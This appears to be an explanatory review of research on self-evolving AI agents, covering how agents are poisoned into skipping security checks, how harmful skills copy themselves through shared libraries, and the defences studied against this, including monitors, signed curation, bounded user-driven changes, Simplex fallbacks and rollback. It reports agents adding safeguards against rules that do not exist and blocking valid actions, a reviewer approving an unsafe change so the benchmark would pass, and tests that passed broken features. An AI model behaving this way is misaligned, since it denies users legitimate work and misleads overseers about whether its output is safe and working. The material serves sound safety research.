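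The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to poison. Its diagnosis prompt calls for general improvements and discourages changes aimed at particular tasks. In early trials with this prompt, the system never wrote the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno then changed the prompt to encourage reusable code. With the model Qwen3.5, the altered system skipped the check in every solution after both poisoned runs.

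Other models resisted even with the altered prompt. One, gpt-oss-120b, wrote an unsafe tool in one run but never used it on the ordinary tasks. Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that kept the check on by default, although it had picked up the habit in the other two systems. Roesner and Kohno also tried to teach agents to add a custom backdoor, but this mostly failed because the agents treated it as a peculiarity of one data source. The habit that agents did learn was already common in ordinary programming, raised the benchmark score, and didn't make ordinary programs fail.

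Skipping the check caused no failures, so further evolution put little pressure on the agents to stop doing it. Roesner and Kohno took one poisoned agent from each system and let it evolve further on different tasks. The table shows how many of each agent's next 30 solutions skipped the check.

| Tasks used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
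|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to remove this habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last benchmark worked best, but its designers already knew what the habit was. Only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a milder version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool without removing the unsafe one.

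Unlike Thompson's backdoor, these habits were visible in the agents' instructions and tools, so a person who looked could have found them. The experiments also used small benchmarks in which every task was poisoned, so it is unclear whether a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect.

### Skills that copy themselves

Harmful code can also spread through the skills that agents save and share. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) added eight harmful skills to a library of 232 harmless ones. Their agents wrote a new tool for each programming task, using similar skills from the library as examples. The researchers presented the dangerous code in the harmful skills as a standard part that every tool should include. Across six language models, the agents copied it into new skills in 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 tasks. Nearly all of these copies ran, though only in a sealed-off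 test environment. Without the claim that the code was standard, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied it in 11.1% of tasks.

Wu and colleagues then removed the original eight skills after the first round and continued for five more. In each round, the agents' new skills replaced half the library. With Qwen3, the share of tasks that produced a harmful skill rose to 68%, because the agents were now copying from their own earlier copies. The infection also persisted with two other models, faded slowly with a fourth, and disappeared at once with the remaining two.

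Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a formula from the study of epidemics. The average number of new harmful skills that each existing one produces per round is

ρ = *c* × *q* × φ

where *c* is the chance that an agent copies the harmful code after retrieving it, *q* is the number of times agents retrieve the skill in a round, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. Suppose agents copy the code half the time and half of the new skills stay. If agents retrieve each harmful skill three times a round, ρ is 0.75 and the infection dies out. If they retrieve it five times, ρ is 1.25 and the infection grows.

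Qwen3 wrote general-purpose skills that matched many later tasks. DeepSeek copied harmful code more readily, but its skills were so specific that agents didn't retrieve them for later tasks, and its infection disappeared. The formula wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would spread, because it doesn't account for copies competing to be retrieved. The set-up favoured spreading, because the agents had to write a skill for every task and the library changed quickly.

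### Which defences have worked?

Recording where each skill came from should help an owner find the copies, but whether this prevents harm is less clear. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents learn from a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then cleared everything except their saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them later caused harm during new, harmless tasks.

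Their defence, SafeEvolve, records each skill's origin, revisions and results, and uses this history to remove unsafe steps and retire skills that cause harm. In tests with one agent and two learning methods, it reduced harm on the new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a version that checked whether repaired skills were still useful, harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of the tasks.

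SecureClaw, a security tool based on fixed rules, did about as well, with harm in 4.7% of attempts and 60.0% of tasks completed. Each figure covers 150 attempts, so SafeEvolve avoided harm in only one more attempt than SecureClaw. SafeEvolve much more often kept the agent from retrieving unsafe skills. Mao and colleagues did not test how much the recorded history contributed by itself.

Prompts are easy to add and sometimes very effective. Wu and colleagues told agents to distrust any text in a skill that demanded exact copying. This cut the copying rate to at most 1.8% in the main test, with no significant loss in completed tasks. But the prompt targeted how this particular attack worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine's preference for general improvements may protect against more kinds of attack, although its designers didn't intend it as a security measure and the evidence comes from early trials.

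Results for drift are weaker. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, harmful code fell only from 20.6% to 13.1%. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) also found that prompts reduced harmful responses, but agents refused more requests and malicious skills still entered their libraries, where they could cause trouble later.

Security tests catch the attacks their designers expect but can miss others. In the *EVOMAL* experiments, a code scanner flagged all eight planted skills, but only two after the researchers changed one line. Another detector also flagged all eight, along with 47% of the harmless skills. Blocking the original skills by name caught none of the 275 copies, because the agents had renamed them.

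A reviewer that looks only for security problems may do better than one that also considers the score. Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer to the Self-Improving Coding Agent. In the first round, it approved the harmful change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail the benchmark. In the second, it required a safer version, and the resulting solutions were all safe. Das and colleagues instead used a monitor that checked an agent's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well for harmful tools, since an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

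Restricting agents to trusted sources gives the strongest guarantee against the spread of harmful skills. Wu and colleagues propose that agents retrieve only skills that a trusted curator has signed, while new skills wait in quarantine. They prove that unsigned copies have almost no chance of spreading under this rule, as long as nobody can forge the signature. The curator can still sign a harmful skill by mistake, and agents have to wait before reusing what they have learned. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a shared library, where one bad skill can reach many owners.

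If poisoning gets through anyway, the owner can return to an earlier version, but only after working out when it began.

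## How can software adapt to the unforeseen without losing what it already does?

Even a correct lesson from an honest source can do damage, because a change that helps software handle a new situation may make it worse at handling old ones. An owner wants the software to meet needs nobody foresaw and keep the abilities it already has.

### Going beyond the original design

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) makes the idea of an operational domain more exact. Its "operational design domain" consists of the requirements, constraints and context that a system is built for. The paper represents this domain as a set of pairs (*u*, *c*), where the system can deliver usefulness *u* in context *c* while satisfying its requirements and constraints.

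Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send packets of data by radio to a central gateway. The network can carry up to 30 packets per second when there is little interference, but only 10 at the worst level its designers planned for. A managing program sets the radios to low, medium or high power. High power gets more packets through, but it shortens the network's life from 5–8 years to 1–3. None of these settings can deliver 40 packets per second. To reach that rate, the system would have to evolve:

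1. The owners ask for up to 40 packets per second, which lies outside the system's domain. In other cases an anomaly detector would notice the problem, and the system would first switch to a safe state.
2. The request becomes an "evolution target" of 20 to 40 packets per second at interference levels from 0 to −20 dB. On this scale, −20 dB is worse than 0.
3. The system searches an online store of components and finds a radio module that can switch between two frequencies. The module's data sheet lists up to 50 packets per second at levels down to −30 dB.
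4. The system tries a version of itself with the new module in a sandbox, and installs it if the results meet the target.

Weyns and Andersson write the result as

new domain = old domain ∪ evolution target

The symbol ∪ means that the new domain contains everything in either of the other two, so the formula holds only if the system loses nothing. Testing the target alone can't establish this, because the new radio might deliver 40 packets per second but drain the batteries in six months. Tests in the sandbox would also have to cover conditions that the old version handled. That is hard to do thoroughly because, as Weyns and Andersson acknowledge, the exact boundaries of a domain are often unknown. They describe their design as partly speculative.

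In the example, people supplied the target. If the system detected an anomaly by itself, it would take the target from the data sheet of whatever component it found. The target would then reflect what the component can do, which may not be what users need.

*Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) describes a prototype agent that works out new goals for itself. It operates alongside other agents in a simulated world inspired by Deliveroo.js, a delivery game. It starts with a description of the world and a few basic commands, but no goals. When it perceives something that its current knowledge and goals can't deal with, a separate module uses a language model to propose a new goal and write code to pursue it. The agent tries the code in the game, keeps what works and discards the rest.

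The agent discovered workable goals and wrote code that achieved them, but it had trouble retaining successful behaviour and became less reliable as the world grew more complex. The prototype shows that software can derive its own requirements, but Robol and Giorgini give no success rates, so it is unclear how often it gets them right.

### Two ways for a neural network to fail

After a neural network trains on new tasks, it can become much worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A network can also become less able to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Either problem can occur without the other.

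In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the second problem by giving image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 images for training and 200 for testing. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores meant that a network was learning less well. Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. Many of their units, the small calculating elements that make up a network, had become inactive or duplicated one another.

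In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and it finished with 5% lower accuracy. Forgetting did not cause the decline, because the network kept training on all the earlier kinds.

Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by occasionally resetting the units that contributed least. A reset unit starts with no influence on the output, so it doesn't disturb what the network has already learned. In the 100-object experiment, they reset only about one unit in the last layer every 200 training steps. Resetting units keeps a network able to learn, but it isn't designed to preserve the network's performance on old tasks.

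These networks were far smaller than current language models. A systematic study of large models would have been too expensive in 2024. The usual way to add a lot of new knowledge to a large model was to train a new one on the old and new data together, which could cost millions of dollars.

By 2026 companies could update large models more often. Cursor does this with Composer, but it pools the experience of many users. Zhou and colleagues list 14 coding products, none of which documents lasting changes to a model's weights based on one user's project. The products keep notes, skills or changes to the harness instead.

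Research models still forget. SEAL got worse at questions about earlier texts, and *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in two small models that trained themselves on anatomy questions, then biochemistry, then dentistry. With a penalty for changing important weights, the larger model, which has 3 billion weights, ended at 70.3% on anatomy instead of 68.9%, and the smaller one at 30.5% instead of 29.4%. The smaller model's scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Neither experiment shows how badly the largest models would forget if they learned continuously.

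### Notes and skills decay too

An agent whose weights never change can still lose what it has learned by damaging its own notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, followed an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse". This is a single case, but any method that lets a model rewrite everything at once runs the same risk.

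Repeated rewriting can also gradually remove a skill's most useful details, which are the ones the model wouldn't produce by itself. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills that, after repeated rewriting, came to resemble what the model would have written without the original. The researchers then tested the effect of deleting about a quarter of each original skill. Deleting details that the model never produced by itself lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while deleting the same number of words that it did sometimes produce raised the rate by only 0.6 points.

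Adding skills without rewriting them causes a different problem. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, had an agent learn from 50 command-line tasks over five rounds and keep every skill it wrote. Its score peaked in the third round, then fell to only two points above its first-round score. Some skills were harmful by themselves, and others only in combination, because their instructions conflicted.

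Deleting the skills responsible recovered only 17% of the loss. The agent had seen the faulty skills when it wrote later ones, so the later ones repeated their mistakes. Harmful code spread in much the same way in the *EVOMAL* experiments, but nobody had planted the faulty skills here. Shang and colleagues call the damage "structurally irreversible", which is too strong, since an owner with a copy of the third-round library could restore it, though that would also discard every good skill written since. *SkillFlow* (2026) likewise reports that incorrect early skills can do lasting harm.

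An agent may even add safeguards against faults that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five language models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose safeguards for the agent playing it. Every move was legal. One safeguard blocked violations of a "special rule" that the game didn't have. When some of the records happened to include a repeated square, the models turned this safeguard on in 15 of 60 runs, often citing the repetition as a violation. They never turned it on in the 60 runs where the records had no such pattern.

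One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general. The mistake disappeared when the instructions no longer implied that there were failures to fix, when they stated that the list of rules was complete, or when the pattern didn't resemble a rule from a familiar game.

Wang and colleagues then ran a loop in which models could add safeguards but not remove them. The safeguard for the imaginary rule was present in one of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. It blocked nothing, so it never lowered a test score, and there was no reason to reject it based on the tests.

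Unnecessary checks can do harm in a more complicated system. Yu and colleagues started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and let a model revise it using failures on harder ones. The model kept adding checks, and the workflow began to reject valid but slightly unusual actions. It ended up averaging 41.8% on the simple tasks. A second version, whose instructions included reminders of what the original workflow did well, scored 52.8%.

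### What the remedies cost

An owner can replay old tasks, either by training on them again or by using them to test each update. Shang and colleagues used them for testing. Before a new skill entered the agent's working library, their gate checked its format and then tried it on 14 held-out tasks. A language model also reviewed it for false or unsafe advice. Skills that passed then had to improve the score in combination with the others. The gated agent improved in every round and finished ten points above the ungated agent's best score, with about a fifth as many skills. These experiments were small enough that one task could move a score by two to four points.

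Replay slows adaptation and uses more computing as the set of old tasks grows. It can also block useful changes. Shang and colleagues' gated agent did slightly worse at first because the gate rejected some harmless skills. Replay also doesn't preserve a network's ability to learn. In Dohare and colleagues' 100-object experiment, the network still fell behind even though it trained on all the old images.

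Small local edits put less at risk. Zhang and colleagues store an agent's notes as separate items, each with a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model proposes a few new or corrected items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single step can erase everything. With neural networks, the equivalent is to penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks. The version that Yu and colleagues used minimises

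error on new tasks + λ × ½ ∑ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance to old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5λ to the total if its importance is 100, but only 0.005λ if its importance is 1. The network therefore tends to learn by changing weights that are less important to old tasks.

These safeguards limit how far the software can change. Yu and colleagues prove that, when updates are small and the penalty is strong, doubling λ cuts the upper limit on damage to old tasks to a quarter but also roughly halves the size of the update. Separate notes have a similar weakness, because one mistaken assumption may appear in dozens of items and take dozens of edits to remove. Still, limiting changes doesn't always reduce learning. The customer-service workflow with reminders also did better on the hard tasks, scoring 33.4%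 compared with 23.9%, probably because many of the changes it avoided were useless.

Software built from separate modules can gain a new ability without changes to its existing ones. Zhou and colleagues describe DeepSeek Harness, in which tools, storage and even the main working loop are plugins. An agent can try a new plugin temporarily and unload it if it fails. If it works, the owner can test it more widely before adding it to the standard set-up. But a lesson stored in one module doesn't automatically improve the others, and a change to the connections between modules can still break several modules at once.

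The agent also has to pick the right skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment by Li in which an agent chose correctly 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, but only 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. An old skill can therefore become useless even though nobody has changed it. In 46% of the selection errors in *Skill++* (2026), the agent picked a similar new skill instead of the one it needed. Refining the information used to select skills nearly eliminated these errors, and the agent also chose new skills correctly more often.

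Expiry and deletion keep a library small. GitHub Copilot checks a stored fact against the current code before using it and drops facts that go unused. In *SkillForge* (2026), retiring some of a library's skills cut it from 121 to 95 and raised the score on a simulated shopping site from 75.9% to 78.4%.

Deletion is risky for abilities that are rarely needed but important. A shop's agent may use its stocktaking skill only once a year, so a rule that removes skills it hasn't used lately would delete that one. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a library with limited space lost useful geometry skills in this way when the agent moved on to number theory. Merging similar skills also saves space, but *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) warns that it can make it less clear when each one applies. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes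 a system that bans harmful skills permanently but retires a skill if the model has learned it well enough to manage without the library's version. The system can create a retired skill again if the model later forgets it.

Updating an outdated skill would be better than deleting it, but agents can't yet do this reliably. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test by Duan and colleagues that used 105 software releases that each made some skills outdated. The best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating them.

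### Measuring both sides

An owner can see what each update gained and lost by testing the software on every group of tasks afterward. Suppose a web shop's agent learns to handle refunds, then foreign orders, then subscriptions. The invented scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Task group | Original agent | After learning refunds | After learning foreign orders | After learning subscriptions |
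|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50 | 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Foreign orders | 40 | 46 | 75 | 71 |
| Subscriptions | 30 | 33 | 38 | 60 |

The average score rises from 40% to 66%, but the agent loses some of what it had already learned. Retention is the change in each group's score since the agent learned that group. Scores fell from 80% to 68% on refunds and from 75% to 71% on foreign orders, an average change of −8 points. Researchers call this average change backward transfer.

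Forward transfer measures whether earlier lessons help with tasks the agent hasn't yet learned. The agent's score on foreign orders rose from 40 to 46 before it learned about them, and its score on subscriptions rose from 30 to 38 before it learned about those. Forward transfer is the average of the two gains, +7.

The table can also show signs of a loss of plasticity. The agent gained 30 points from learning refunds, 29 from foreign orders and 22 from subscriptions. Subscriptions may be harder to learn, so the owner would also have to teach them to a fresh copy of the original agent. If the copy reached 70%, compared with the experienced agent's 60%, that would suggest the earlier updates had made learning harder. Zhou and colleagues also recommend repeating the sequence in different orders, since an early lesson can affect everything that follows.

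Both kinds of transfer matter because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), the GEPA method had a backward transfer of +14.9% on one benchmark but a forward transfer of −4.0%. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes two methods that forgot little but did not improve performance on less familiar tasks. A third, SkillBoost, improved performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks and reduced forgetting, so a method can improve on new tasks without forgetting more.

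A lower score on old tasks isn't always a loss, however. When the law on refunds changes, an agent that follows the new law should fail tests written for the old one. Someone has to decide which old behaviours the software should keep, and change the tests for the rest.

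## Who decides what the software may change, and can a bad change be undone?

Users are usually the first to notice what a program lacks, but its owner has to keep it secure and working for everyone else. The owner could set an evolution boundary, the limits within which the software may change, and let users choose any changes inside it.

### An e-mail program that its users can change

*User-Guided Evolution* (Dong, Tinnes and colleagues, 2026) reports on SELF, a system the researchers added to Mailspring, an open-source e-mail program. Most of them work at the engineering company Siemens. A user describes a change in ordinary language, and AI agents edit Mailspring's source code to make it. The user never sees the code, but can keep the result or press undo.

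The boundary follows divisions that Mailspring's code already had. Agents may change the parts that users see and work with, such as menus, the message editor and the sidebar. They may not change the synchronisation engine, which exchanges mail with the server, or the main process, which runs the program. They also may not change SELF itself or the systems that build and test Mailspring. Mailspring must remain an e-mail program, and no change may expose passwords or extract messages in bulk.

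SELF checks the boundary once on the request and again on the result:

1. **Check the request.** One agent, which can read the code but not edit it, works out what the user wants and asks questions if necessary. It then decides whether the boundary allows the change.
2. **Write the code.** Another agent edits a separate branch of the code, without network access or a command line. Ordinary program code inspects every edit and blocks any that touch protected files or load forbidden modules.
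3. **Check the result.** SELF checks the finished change against the boundary again and runs Mailspring's full set of tests. If something fails, the agent gets up to ten chances to repair it.
4. **Switch over.** SELF briefly tests the new version and then makes it the active one.

The result has to be checked because a reasonable request can lead to an unacceptable change. Suppose a user asks for her messages to be translated, and the agent writes code that sends all her mail to an outside service. SELF would block the usual modules for connecting to a network. But the code can still use Mailspring's own functions for network requests and account data, so Dong and colleagues say the checks reduce this risk without eliminating it.

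Mailspring's existing code did not meet the new standard either. It broke the security rules in 184 places, and agents kept getting stuck on violations they hadn't caused and weren't supposed to repair. The researchers solved this by recording the old violations before each change and counting only new ones.

The researchers then submitted 28 requests. Fifteen were the most popular suitable requests on Mailspring's community forum, and eight were requests its maintainers had turned down. The researchers wrote the other five to test whether SELF would refuse them.

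| Source of requests | Requests | Refused as harmful or off-topic | Declined as infeasible | Admitted | Worked as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community favourites | 15 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Turned down by maintainers | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SELF activated 12 of the 13 admitted changes, a median of seven minutes after the request. Ten of those worked as asked and two only partly. The other change, a junk filter that learns from the user, ran out of time.

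SELF refused all five adversarial requests, each within 24 seconds. The requests included a cryptocurrency miner, a fake Microsoft login page for mass mailing, and a setting to turn off SELF's own security checks. However, each request was tried only once, and a check that let through 40% of such requests would still refuse five in a row about 8% of the time. The requests' aims were also stated openly, so the result is little evidence that SELF would refuse a harmful change disguised as an ordinary one.

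### What the boundary kept out and let in

All ten infeasible requests needed changes to protected code, and eight needed changes to the synchronisation engine. The ten included the three most popular requests on the forum. Together, the five community requests that SELF declined had 268 of the 413 votes, or 65%. One of the five, for a way to stop Mailspring grouping messages into conversations, had 178 votes. Without it, the declined share would be 38%.

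SELF was right to decline that request, even though it sounds like a simple switch. The engine archives and labels whole conversations, so changing only the display would have been incomplete. Dong and colleagues suggest that owners use such refusals as evidence of where to widen the boundary. An owner would have to weigh demand for the feature against the risk of damaging people's mailboxes, and could also have developers build it in the usual way.

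The boundary covered security and purpose but not whether a feature was worth having, so it also allowed changes that the maintainers had rejected. One user wanted the dark theme to stop inverting the colours of images, which is harmless as a personal choice. Another wanted a button to check for new mail, which the maintainers had refused because new mail arrives automatically. The agent built the button, but pressing it has no visible effect.

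Both of the partly working features had passed every test. One let users choose a notification sound, but Mailspring's security policy blocked the sound file. The agent's tests had only simulated playing it. The other added Markdown, a simple way of formatting text. Agents could not add new libraries, so the agent reused a basic component already in Mailspring. As a result, tables, task lists and strikethrough did not work. In both cases, the agent's tests relied on the same assumptions as its code, and the researchers found the faults by using the program.

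Each run started from a fresh copy of Mailspring, but real users would accumulate changes. Seven of the 12 activated changes edited the same configuration file, and three edited the same part of the sidebar. Twelve optional changes allow 4,096 combinations, and the study tried only one change at a time. A new release of Mailspring could also conflict with any of the changes.

Dong and colleagues suggest keeping the agent's tests with each change and running them again on every new release. The tests should work better for this than for approving the change, because a test that used to pass and now fails is a clear sign that something has broken. Owners could also move popular changes into the standard product, leaving fewer personal versions to maintain.

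### How coding products approve what they learn

Commercial coding agents mostly learn by keeping notes, and they differ in when anyone checks those notes. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature of Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a command window. The feature is off by default. When a user turns it on, it drafts notes and skills from past sessions and puts them in an inbox. None takes effect until the user approves it. On 18 June 2026, Gemini CLI stopped working for free users and for Google's Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google kept it available through company licences and paid access keys.

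Claude Code saves notes to its memory first, and the user can check them afterwards. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, automatic memory is on by default, and the agent writes notes as it works. The notes are plain text files on the user's computer, which the user can read, edit or delete at any time. Up to 200 lines from the start of the main file load into every session, so a mistaken note there can affect a lot of work before anyone sees it.

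GitHub Copilot stores each fact about a project with references to the code that supports it. Its main check comes just before it uses a fact, when it compares those references with the current branch. GitHub (2026) explains that developers may have later changed the code behind a fact or never adopted it, and that continually cleaning up all the stored facts would be complicated and expensive. Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days.

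Suppose an agent notes where a project keeps its tests, and the developers later move them. Copilot's check should catch the outdated note. Approval in Gemini CLI would not help, because the note was true when the user approved it, and in Claude Code the note would remain until the user or the agent corrected it. Now suppose the agent concludes from one calendar program that every date belongs in universal time. Copilot's check could pass, because the code the note cites might still be there. A person who read the note before approving it would be more likely to notice that the rule was too broad.

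It also matters whom a note affects. Copilot shares facts about a project with everyone who uses its memory on that project, so GitHub creates them only from the work of people with permission to change the code, and the project's owner can delete them. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) changed the prompt for saving a memory to state whether the memory will be personal or shared.

None of these notes can reliably set a boundary. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its notes as context and may not follow them. To block an action regardless of the model's output, the user has to add a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point.

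### Why products keep lessons out of the weights

The 14 products that Zhou and colleagues surveyed appear, from their public documentation, to store what they learn from a user's project outside the model's weights. Companies may be running private trials of training the weights on this information, but they have good reasons to avoid it.

One project provides few examples, and they tend to be similar. A successful repair doesn't show which weights should change. Training on the repair could make the model forget other things, or carry the project's private code and peculiar shortcuts into a model that other customers use. The company would have to test behaviour unrelated to the project, which is expensive. A rollback would remove the good lessons along with the bad one.

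A small set of extra weights for each customer, as in LoRA, would avoid some of these problems. Private code would stay out of the shared model, and the customer could delete the weights. But the weights would still need broad testing, and deleting them would remove every lesson at once. Notes are easier to manage in all these ways, which probably explains why product developers prefer them. Companies such as Cursor do train on many users' combined experience, but they can spread the cost of testing over all their customers.

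### A simple controller in reserve

Any of these checks can let a bad change through. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a way to limit the damage. A complex controller normally runs a machine, while a simple, trusted controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the machine past a safety limit. Simplex suits software that keeps changing, because engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers and updating control systems safely while they ran (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

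*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct no matter who or what wrote the fast program.

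It may be impossible to tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct, so the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller well before the limit. Foo points out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, that a driver can't avoid hitting a wall by braking just before it.

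As an example, suppose a self-evolving program drives a warehouse cart towards a wall. The simple controller can only brake, which slows the cart by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs

stopping distance = *v*² / (2 × 2) = *v*² / 4 metres

The program can speed the cart up by at most 1 metre per second every second. The monitor checks the cart ten times a second, each time calculating what would happen if the program accelerated as hard as possible until the next check.

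At one check, the cart is 5.00 metres from the wall and moving at 4.0 metres per second. By the next check, a tenth of a second later, it could be 4.60 metres away and moving at 4.1. It would then need 4.20 metres to stop, so the monitor leaves the program in control. Suppose the program does accelerate that hard, and the cart is 4.60 metres away at the second check. By the third, it could be 4.18 metres away and moving at 4.2, and would need 4.41 metres to stop. The monitor therefore brakes at the second check, and the cart stops about 40 centimetres from the wall.

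The monitor needs no information about how the program works or whether it has changed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since a controller can become more capable without gaining more power to act unsafely. But the protection depends on the calculation's assumptions. If a wet floor cut the braking to 1.5 metres per second every second, the cart would need 5.60 metres to stop and would hit the wall.

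Sha says engineers must also verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller always runs in time. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used methods from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one could handle.

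Simplex is harder to apply to ordinary software, because it needs a limit that a monitor can measure and a simple program that can take over safely. A web shop could cap the refunds its agent pays each day and pass further requests to a person. The shop has no similar safeguard against the agent e-mailing a customer's details to a stranger, because no other program can undo the disclosure once the message has been sent.

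### Releasing an update in stages

An owner can also limit harm by trying an update on a small scale. In a shadow test, the new version processes copies of real requests, but customers still get the old version's answers. In a canary release, a small share of customers use the new version, and the owner increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest both methods for agents whose parts can change while they run. They add that a task already under way must continue on a compatible version.

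Suppose a shop handles 10,000 orders a day and an update mishandles one in 500. If every customer got the update, it would mishandle about 20 orders a day. If the shop sent 1% of orders to the new version, about two would go wrong in ten days, with an 86% chance of at least one. The shop would lose far fewer orders, but someone would have to notice a mishandled one, and the other customers would have to wait for the update even if it was good.

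Staging also doesn't help when the owner watches the wrong measure, such as whether trial users like a flattering model, or when the trial ends before a fault develops. The customer service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds behaved well for about 60 rounds, so it would have passed a shorter trial.

### What rollback can and cannot restore

Rollback works best when the owner has planned for it. SELF saves every accepted change to Mailspring as a separate version, so the user can undo a change by switching back to the previous version. It records the undo as another version instead of erasing the history, so people can trace what happened. In the prototype, however, the user can undo only the latest change. Removing an earlier one would be harder if later changes had edited the same file.

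Undoing a change may also take more than restoring a note or a piece of code. Zhou and colleagues point out that rollback has to restore anything built from that note or code, such as a search index or a saved configuration. If the software is still running, removing a component must also reverse its effects on the rest of the program. Cordis, the system that loads and unloads plugins in DeepSeek Harness, keeps track of how to reverse these effects, but such guarantees aren't yet standard. The owner also needs a record of which version handled each task, or they may be unable to tell which update to reverse.

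Even a perfect rollback restores only the software. Dong and colleagues warn that a rollback can't necessarily undo effects on the outside world or changes to stored data. Suppose an update makes a shop's agent send 300 customers the wrong delivery date and merge the records of customers who share a name. Rollback stops the agent from repeating these mistakes, but the shop can't recall the messages and has to send corrections. Restoring last night's database would separate the records but would also delete today's orders.

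The shop could have prepared by holding messages for a few minutes before sending them and keeping the original records until the update had been shown to work. Such delays slow a service, so they make most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

As with poisoned skills, deleting a note that records a faulty lesson doesn't remove the copies other agents have made, and the note's owner may have no authority over agents that belong to someone else.

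### Should a person review every change?

Some harm can't be undone, which is a good reason to have a person approve each change first. People know things that the tests and the boundary leave out, such as that Mailspring already collects new mail by itself. They may also question changes that automatic reviewers accept, such as the skipped security check in Roesner and Kohno's experiments. Someone who has to approve a change can also be held responsible for it.

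The main argument against human review is the amount of work. The 12 activated changes to Mailspring took less than an hour and a half in total and added about 5,800 lines, 2,400 for the features and 3,400 for tests. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about eight hours to read the feature code alone and 19 to read everything. That speed is an assumption, since Dong and colleagues did not time any reviewers, but even someone three times as fast would fall well behind. A typical change added only 144 lines of feature code, so a reviewer could easily handle one user's occasional request, but not weekly requests from hundreds of users.

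A long review queue also delays useful changes, and tired reviewers may start approving changes without much thought. People don't have to find every problem, since most of the rules on Aggarwal and Ghalaty's platform came from other sources. But that was a single team, so it doesn't show how much human review a larger system would need.

Reading code isn't always the best use of a person's time. A reviewer might well have missed the fault in Mailspring's notification sound, since the code looked reasonable and the tests passed, but anyone who tried the feature would have noticed that no sound played.

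Companies can make review easier by giving people less to read. Google has Auto Memory make proposals only when the evidence is strong, so many sessions produce no notes to approve. Zhou and colleagues suggest stricter checks for updates that can affect more of the agent's behaviour. A note about one project might need only a check like Copilot's, while a change to the harness would need held-out tests and a way to roll it back.

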